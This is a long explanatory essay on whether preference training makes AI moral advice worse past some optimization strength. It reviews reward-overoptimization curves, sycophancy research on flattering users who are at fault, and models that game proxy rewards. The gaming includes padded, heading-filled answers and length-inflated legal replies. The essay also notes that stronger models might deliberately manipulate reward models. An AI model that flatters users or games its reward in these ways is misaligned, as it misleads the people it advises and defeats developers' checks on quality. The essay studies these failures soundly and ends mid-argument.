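# Does Moral Correctness Peak and Fall as AI Is Trained for Human Approval? Reward Overoptimization Curves as a Model

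## Preference training and the question of approval and moral correctness

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to produce responses that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. They do this after training the network to predict the next word over a vast body of text and then training it on written examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Judged by raters' preferences, it works. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original model, which was more than a hundred times larger.

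People also bring moral questions to these models, often without thinking of them as moral questions. Suppose a user writes that she read her flatmate's private messages, that the flatmate found out and now barely speaks to her, and that surely the flatmate is overreacting. The model could give a backing answer, saying that she was worried, that anyone would have looked and that it will blow over. Or it could give a candid answer, saying that her worry makes sense, but that reading the messages was still wrong and an apology would be a good start. A judgement or piece of advice is morally correct if it is morally right on whichever account of moral truth is under discussion, and on nearly all of them the candid answer does better here. Whether preference training makes a model more likely to give the candid answer depends on how training uses the raters' choices.

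### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for their skill at spotting harmful outputs. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs in which one response is ranked above the other. Rater approval means what raters prefer when they compare responses. It varies between raters, and two of these contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

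Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

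Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If the rewards are equal, the predicted split is 50–50. If A leads by one point, the predicted share of raters who prefer A is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Developers fit the reward model by making the predicted probability of the raters' actual choices as high as possible, which in practice means minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss is 0.31 when the response the rater chose leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

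If 73 in 100 raters prefer the backing answer, a perfectly fitted reward model scores it one point above the candid answer. Each preference counts the same whether the rater found the answer wise or pleasant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces in detail how a bias in the comparisons skews the reward and then the model's behaviour. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and the backing answer is a mild example.

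Fitting a single score to people's choices also assumes that preferences exist and can be measured on one scale. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list these among the assumptions that RLHF inherited from economics and control theory. They use the name "reward model" because it suits a target for optimization better than it suits an accurate representation of human values. Ouyang and colleagues likewise claim only that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The instructions given to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

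### Optimizing against the reward

The score that developers actually optimize is the proxy reward, usually the output of a reward model. In reinforcement learning the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

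R = r − β log(p_new / p_start)

The fraction compares the response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the model at the start of training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty preserves some variety in the responses and keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict raters' judgments, because its scores for very different text may be unreliable.

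The exact ideal solution to this objective is to multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the quarrel example, suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and the answer backing the user scores one point higher. With β = 1, the optimized model backs the user 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred that answer. With β = 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives the candid answer only about once in 22,000 tries, even though 27% of raters preferred it. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction, so a model can come to almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

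Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without changing the model's weights. The developer samples n responses, scores them and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In the quarrel example, the backing answer is chosen unless all n samples are candid, so at n = 4 it is chosen 15 times in 16. Optimization strength is how far training or selection has pushed a model toward high proxy reward. It increases with a larger n, a smaller β or a longer training run.

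### Measuring the distance

To put different strengths on one axis, researchers often use KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. For each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over responses from the new model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a model goes from 50–50 between the two answers to 90–10, the divergence is

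0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The value is zero if training doesn't change the model. A value of one nat means that the new model's responses are, in geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely under the new model as under the old one.

For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues gave a formula that needs nothing but n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n to calculate how far best-of-n sampling moved the output distribution from the original model's, measured as KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound rather than an exact value, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also treats it as a bound. The 2024 paper's counterexample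 is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples the developer draws, the most that best-of-n can do is select the same output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats.

| n | Formula (nats) | True value with two equally likely answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples. Long free-text answers come close to meeting this condition, because a model can word the same advice in countless ways. The correction therefore changes the curves for ordinary chat responses very little.

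When reading the overoptimization curves as evidence about morals, it matters that KL divergence measures change in a model's whole distribution of texts, not just in its moral disposition. A moral disposition is a model's stable tendency to judge, advise or act in a certain way on moral matters, such as how often it backs users who are in the wrong. A model that starts out backing them half the time must move at least 0.69 nats to end up backing them always. Best-of-1,000 sampling can move the distribution by almost 6 nats, but much of that movement may be in wording and length. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the disposition stayed the same, either. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal, and they advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

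### When the measures disagree

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers have studied this effect in reward models by optimizing a proxy reward while tracking a gold reward, the score they treat as ground truth. In the main studies, the gold reward is the output of a larger reward model standing in for human raters. As optimization increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward often rises, peaks and falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with human raters as the judges. The peak is the optimization strength at which the gold reward is highest. Overoptimization is any optimization beyond the peak, and the break-even point is the strength at which the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value.

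Moral advice can be measured by its reward-model score, by raters' approval, and by its moral correctness. Suppose most raters prefer a short, candid answer to the flatmate question, but the reward model has learned from other comparisons that longer responses tend to win. It may then give a higher proxy reward to a long answer that backs the user, even though the candid one is morally better and raters prefer it. The difference between what the reward model scores highly and what raters approve of is the reward-model gap. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar length bias when they had people edit summaries to improve them. Where the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

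Suppose instead that the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, and the raters favour the backing answer. Proxy reward and rater approval then agree, but both are wrong. This is the rater gap, the difference between what raters approve of and what is morally correct. More comparisons or a larger reward model won't close it, since they only help predict the raters more accurately. The two gaps can cancel when raters favour the backing answer and the reward model doesn't predict this, in which case a better reward model would lead to worse advice.

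Some evidence suggests that people do reward backing of this kind. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models told them otherwise in 51% of cases on average. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants read an answer to a made-up dispute; in the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Those answers also left participants surer that they (or the person in the story) had been in the right, and reduced their willingness to apologize or make amends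 by 28% in the reading experiment and 10% in the live one. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has three experiments and 2,405 participants, with the same main result.

Cheng and colleagues' findings apply only imperfectly to preference training. Their participants judged advice about their own quarrel, or imagined themselves in someone else's, whereas a paid rater usually has no stake in the dispute and might well prefer candour. *ELEPHANT* (2025) provides more direct evidence, having examined comparison datasets of the kind developers train on and found that they too implicitly reward preserving a user's self-image. A Reddit verdict is also a form of approval, though it comes from onlookers instead of the person advised. Treating that verdict as moral correctness is easier when someone has read a flatmate's messages than in disputes where decent people disagree.

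Sycophancy in a model does not prove that preference training caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's social sycophancy score rose from 53% after pre-training to 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. These results weaken the simplest explanation, that sycophancy comes entirely from raters favoring answers that flatter the user. They don't show what stronger optimization would do, because the paper compares successive stages of finished training recipes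 and does not test a series of increasing optimization strengths.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves capture only the mismatch between a reward model and its ground-truth labels. They leave out any further mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, which includes the rater gap. Nobody appears to have plotted moral correctness against optimization strength, so an answer has to draw on curves for other quantities and on studies of moral judgement that include no curves. Debunking arguments also cast doubt on whether human moral approval ever tracked an independent moral truth. It remains open whether moral correctness rises and then falls as a model gets better at winning approval, as gold reward does, and if so, at what optimization strength it peaks.

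## How gold reward rises and falls as a proxy is optimized

Stiennon and colleagues plotted an early curve of this kind using human judgments of summaries. They trained several versions of their summarization model by reinforcement learning, each with a different penalty for drifting from the starting model. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preference. The paper prints samples from a version that had moved 250 nats from the starting model.

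That evidence comes from one task and an early version of the reward model. Extending it is also expensive. Estimating how often people prefer one model's answers to another's takes many labels, especially when the difference is small, and fitting a formula to the curve requires such estimates at many optimization strengths.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They started with a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It wrote pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response always counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons at almost no cost. They set aside a tenth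 of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score of the resulting responses.

A gold reward of zero is the average gold score of the starting model's responses, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. So a gold reward of 1 means that the average response after optimization scores as high as a response one standard deviation above the starting model's average.

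The proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) explain that this imitates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. The imitation is imperfect because the gold model and the proxies are networks of the same family, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could make the synthetic results differ from real ones.

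The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest score from a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was the highest of the three. So a peak in the average curve doesn't mean that the top answer to every prompt gets worse beyond it.

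### The formulas, their peaks and their break-even points

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In these terms, gold reward under best-of-n followed

R = d(a − b d)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b log d).

The coefficient a sets how fast gold reward climbs at first, and b sets how sharply the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

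Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the rest of the curve well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is more of a convenience. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which can't be right, so it probably fails close to the starting model. Gao and colleagues kept it because one alternative extrapolated worse and the others needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

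The peaks follow from a little calculus. For best-of-n the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

d = a/(2b).

Gold reward at the peak is a²/(4b). It returns to its starting value when a − bd = 0, or d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak. Since KL is the square of distance, this point is at four times the peak's KL.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which reaches zero at

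d = exp(a/b − 1).

Gold reward returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b). This distance is e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak, so the KL there is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

The coefficients cancel if we measure both distance from the starting model and gain in gold reward relative to their values at the peak. If x is the relative distance, the relative gain is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

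| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

A model past the peak can still have a much higher gold reward than it had at the start. In the table, a model optimized to twice the peak's KL is overoptimized but keeps more than four fifths of the peak gain. The curve is so flat near the peak that it would be hard to tell from a handful of measurements which side a model is on. At least three quarters of the peak gain comes in the first quarter of the KL needed to reach the peak.

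With made-up coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n peak lies at 4 nats, which takes about 148 samples per prompt. Increasing to 1,000 samples loses only 5% of the peak gain, and 60,000 loses about a third. The break-even point, at 16 nats, would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Nobody samples that much, so with coefficients like these a best-of-n developer could routinely overoptimize and never do worse than the starting model. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, since the model can drift further with every training step.

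### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while holding the language model and the amount of data fixed. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, and b shrank as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size. With larger reward models, gold reward therefore reached a higher peak, and did so after more optimization.

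How much further depends very sensitively on b, because in reinforcement learning the peak's distance grows exponentially with a/b. If a/b is 2, the peak lies at about 7.4 nats. If b then falls by a fifth, a/b becomes 2.5 and the peak moves to about 20 nats. Misjudging b by a fifth would therefore misplace the peak by a factor of nearly three.

Training reward models on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. One pass over four times as many comparisons improved gold reward a great deal, but four passes over the same comparisons left it unchanged. Gao and colleagues suspected, on what they call weak evidence, that only the reward model's final accuracy matters. Under this hypothesis, a small model trained on a lot of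 data and a large one trained on little would be equally robust to optimization if they predicted held-out comparisons equally well.

A 6-billion-parameter language model started from a better position and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. The larger model did not exploit the proxy's weak spots sooner, although two sizes are thin evidence. Gao and colleagues caution that both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect that their formulas could break down for models strong enough to do so.

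Surprisingly, adding the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at any given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, which a developer could also reach by stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this finding may depend on their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a fresh reward model to them. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds, each covering an equal share of the total distance d:

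R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Splitting a run of distance d into k rounds adds b d log k to the gold reward. Each round acts like a short new run that covers only d/k, where the curve is still steep, and the k gains add up. If this held exactly, four rounds would put the peak at four times the distance, or sixteen times the KL, and make it four times as high. Such gains are implausible for large k. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues, who didn't run the experiment, expect the calculation to fail once each round becomes very short.

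Some evidence suggests that retraining the reward model helps. In a summarization experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, the method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning until it first retrained the reward model, after 100,000 samples. It then improved markedly, while ordinary reinforcement learning stagnated. This fits the idea that a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on, but it doesn't test the formula for k rounds.

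### Why KL does not compare methods

A peak at, say, 10 nats means different things for different methods. Best-of-n picks from responses that the starting model already writes, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 samples per prompt to move as far as Stiennon and colleagues' version at 250 nats.

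When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gold reward and later reached a higher peak. KL still gives orderly curves for a single method with fixed settings. But a peak measured under best-of-n can't be carried over to a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the multiples of 4 and 7.4 apply only within their own methods.

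### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the ideal solution described earlier, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and works backward from probabilities to rewards. Each response's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied rewards fit the raters' choices.

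Overoptimization can occur even without a separate proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. In place of gold reward, they used a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Where β allowed a large KL, the models often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and got worse after that.

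The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less and, under IPO, hardly declined. This difference need not contradict Gao and colleagues' findings, because in direct training the same network supplies both the responses and the implied reward. Making that network larger is partly like using a larger reward model, which also delayed the peak in their experiments.

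The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But Rafailov and colleagues report that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data confirm a hump but don't show which formula describes it better. The choice of formula changes the break-even point, which is at four times the peak's KL under the best-of-n formula and more than seven times under the reinforcement-learning formula.

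They also looked for a warning sign in the training statistics and found none. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy in predicting raters' choices was strongly related to the quality of the summaries. A developer would therefore need an independent measure of quality to notice that the peak had passed. Correcting for length didn't remove the fall.

### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

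Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The argument treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply. First, a shift of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), however well informed it is. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others. The developer can do no better than pick the best of the responses that appear in the data and suit the prompt, and the best of m normal draws lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. If p is the chance that a response suits a given prompt, the two limits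 together give

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The lower of the two limits applies. The resulting advice is to set K near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one lets the optimizer exploit the proxy's errors. The recommended budget grows slowly with the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it by only 0.7 nats, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 6.

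Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They built 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, they raised n until gold reward peaked, and recorded its height. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

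The exact form is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, too close to the square root's result to tell which fits better, and it fit slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels were free of noise. Either way, the returns to more data diminish steeply. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed, so the law seems to hold under some departure from the theory's assumptions. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a language model against the proxies. They leave human preferences and actual training to future work.

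Their bound also levels off at large K and never decreases. It describes how high the peak can be, but not how steeply gold reward falls afterward.

### A fall under AI judges

Some recent training methods replace the learned reward model with a language model that grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to supply the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one that cost twenty times as much graded the model on 1,000 other medical questions with physician-written rubrics. The stronger judge's score served as the gold reward.

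In the medical run, gold and proxy reward both rose at first. Gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while proxy reward climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, gold reward fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By the end of the medical run, the weaker judge marked 88% of the criteria as met and the stronger judge 49%. Almost all their disagreements were over criteria that only the weaker judge marked as met. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

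If the stronger judge were harsher by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower by that amount but wouldn't bend downward. The curve could bend downward if the judge's errors changed as the model's style changed, and Yang, Guo and colleagues concede that their comparison alone can't rule this out. Nearly all their results also come from one training run per setting. The kind of answer the model wrote late in training makes the overoptimization reading more likely.

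As a remedy, they left out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion was rewarded every time. With about half the criteria missing, the peaks hardly changed, at 31.5% in medicine and 69.8% in science. The later decline was milder, and average gold reward over steps 400 to 600 was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. So two training methods can reach similar peaks in gold reward but lose different amounts afterward.

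### Curves with other shapes

A proxy can be wrong without causing gold reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so gold reward keeps rising with more best-of-n sampling. Gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors are concentrated in the responses that optimization favours.

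In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) argue that under best-of-n and similar selection methods, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Wahi lists the four possible shapes as steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where a rise turns into a fall the hacking threshold.

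The four shapes come from how true quality changes as proxy reward increases across all the responses to a prompt. Raising n shifts selection toward the responses with the highest proxy reward. If quality rises throughout the ranking, the selected response improves as n grows. If quality falls throughout, the selected response gets worse from the first extra sample. If quality rises over most of the ranking and drops near the top, the result is the familiar hump, and the reverse pattern gives a dip.

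Suppose quality is 1.5u − u², where u is a response's position on the line from 0 to 1. Quality is highest at u = 0.75. A single random sample has an average quality of 0.417. Best-of-5 raises the average to its peak of 0.536. As n increases further, the average falls toward 0.5, the quality of the response with the highest proxy reward. It never returns to 0.417, so this curve has no break-even point. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, by contrast, falls without limit. It fits their data out to about 10 nats, but the fall may not continue at the same rate beyond that. A break-even point calculated from the formula may therefore lie where the real curve has already levelled off.

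Proxy reward can climb with no initial gain in correctness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Proxy reward climbed steadily, while a correctness score that they logged during training but did not reward stayed flat near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0%, which is chance, to 7.2%.

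As far as anyone can tell, the model hadn't become much worse at law. Its responses grew to fill the 256-token limit, which cut off the required answer line at the end. Before training, 90% of responses contained a properly formatted answer, and afterwards 11% did. Of the roughly 35 properly formatted answers after training, 66% were right, compared with 56% before. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same figure fell from 54% to 20%, but the 20% is based on only five answers. The researchers built the crude proxy by hand, and no rater ever approved its scores. The experiment shows what optimization can do when a proxy is almost unrelated to correctness from the start, which is probably rare in preference training.

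The choice of gold measure made a large difference in this experiment. The logged score gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, it averaged about 0.10 before training and 0.03 after. The drop was small because a model that stops answering also avoids the penalty for wrong answers. Accuracy on the same responses collapsed. Anyone who plots moral correctness will also have to decide how to score advice that never reaches a verdict.

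## Putting moral correctness in the place of gold reward

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model stands in for human raters, so a fall in gold reward means that the responses have become worse by the simulated raters' standard. Applying the same curve to morality puts human approval in the place of the proxy reward and moral correctness in the place of gold reward.

| | What is optimized | What counts as the truth | Where the error lies |
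|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' experiments | Proxy reward | Gold reward, standing for rater approval | Reward-model gap |
| Moral reading | Rater approval | Moral correctness | Rater gap |

Rater approval is the target in one row and the proxy for moral correctness in the other. The measured curves therefore show how far to trust a reward model to predict rater approval, but not how far to trust raters' moral judgments. Moral correctness may well peak and then fall, but showing this would take a separate argument.

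### The mismatch that the experiments left out

Gao and colleagues treat the mismatch between labels and human intent as a second source of overoptimization and say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their work. Some of the mismatch is mundane, as when a rater picks an option that only appears to be what she wants. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. They also cite two papers on the more philosophical side of the problem, one on inferring preferences from behaviour and one on the incoherence of moral and legal judgements.

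The rater gap is somewhat wider than this mismatch. A rater may want an answer that takes the user's side and choose one that does. Her label then matches her intent, but the advice may still be wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether someone who knew everything about a person's behaviour could work out what that person wants. They divide the person into a reward function R (what she wants) and a planner p (whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases). Her behaviour π is the planner applied to the reward:

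π = p(R)

This is one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. In the third, she wants the opposite and reliably picks the option she likes least. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about as simple, in which the reward is reversed and the planner reverses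 it back. The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and the further claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones rests on an informal argument.

In their poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Watching Alice in other situations would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret each other this way already rely on many assumptions about what humans want.

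There are likewise two possible explanations for why 73 in 100 raters prefer the answer that backs the user in the flatmate case. They may value loyalty to the user and choose accordingly, or they may value good advice but have a weakness for reassurance. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't settle which is true, because the theorem applies even when behaviour is known perfectly. It would take what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a belief about what people want or which of their choices are mistakes. Observation alone can't supply that belief.

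Preference training already assumes that raters' errors are random variation around their true values. For two options, the Bradley-Terry formula is equivalent to the standard model of a "noisily rational" person, who chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to its value. A consistent bias toward reassurance isn't random, so the reward model treats reassurance as something raters value.

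Raters' choices still have value. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions, plus enough data, could be sufficient to infer what a person wants. Their theorem is also about what a person wants, which may not be morally right. For the rater gap, it shows that comparisons alone can't reveal how large the gap is, which is a fairly limited but important result.

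### Judgements that change with the company they keep

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues give evidence that approval is unstable. They asked 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas, to judge one legal case by itself, and then a second case, involving a different kind of harm, in comparison with the first. In one case from an example pair, a childproof safety cap failed and a child was hospitalized; in the other, a company sold repainted cars as new. The median punitive award in injury cases was $1 million when participants judged them alone and $2.25 million when they compared them with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly.

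Sunstein and colleagues explain this by the way people choose a standard of comparison. Someone who reads about a fraud compares it with other frauds, and someone who reads about an injury compares it with other injuries. People give little weight to the fact that injuries are generally worse than financial losses until they see the two cases side by side. Their ratings of how severely to punish shifted in the same way, so the effect isn't only due to difficulty with dollar amounts.

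The same case can't deserve both awards, so at least one of the two median verdicts was wrong, possibly the comparative one. Sunstein and colleagues think people would have more confidence in judgements made with a wider view, but they also say that a coherent set of judgements can still be bad. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues replied to critics in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, acknowledging that Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells found only mixed support for the claims in data on real punitive damages, and that Mark Kelman questioned how much coherence matters.

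Raters in preference training have one advantage over these jurors, which is that they rank answers to the same prompt and don't have to convert their views into dollars. In earlier work by the same team, groups that differed in income, education, race, age and sex agreed on average about how to rank personal injury cases, and the dollar amounts varied most.

But a rater usually sees one dispute at a time. She might approve of a lenient answer to a user who read a flatmate's messages and a severe answer to one who overcharged a friend, but reject the pair if she saw them together. A model trained on her separate approvals would learn to give both answers. Nobody in the Texas study rated chatbot answers, so this is an extrapolation, though a fairly small one.

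### How the two gaps combine

Developers usually optimize the reward model's score, which is a proxy for rater approval, which is in turn an imperfect guide to moral correctness. To see how these two relationships combine in a simple case, suppose that proxy reward, approval and correctness are jointly normal (Gaussian), each measured in standard deviations from its average over the starting model's responses. Suppose also that proxy and approval have a correlation of 0.8, that approval and correctness have a correlation of 0.7, and that the proxy is related to correctness only through approval. Once a response's approval is known, its proxy score then gives no further information about whether it is morally correct.

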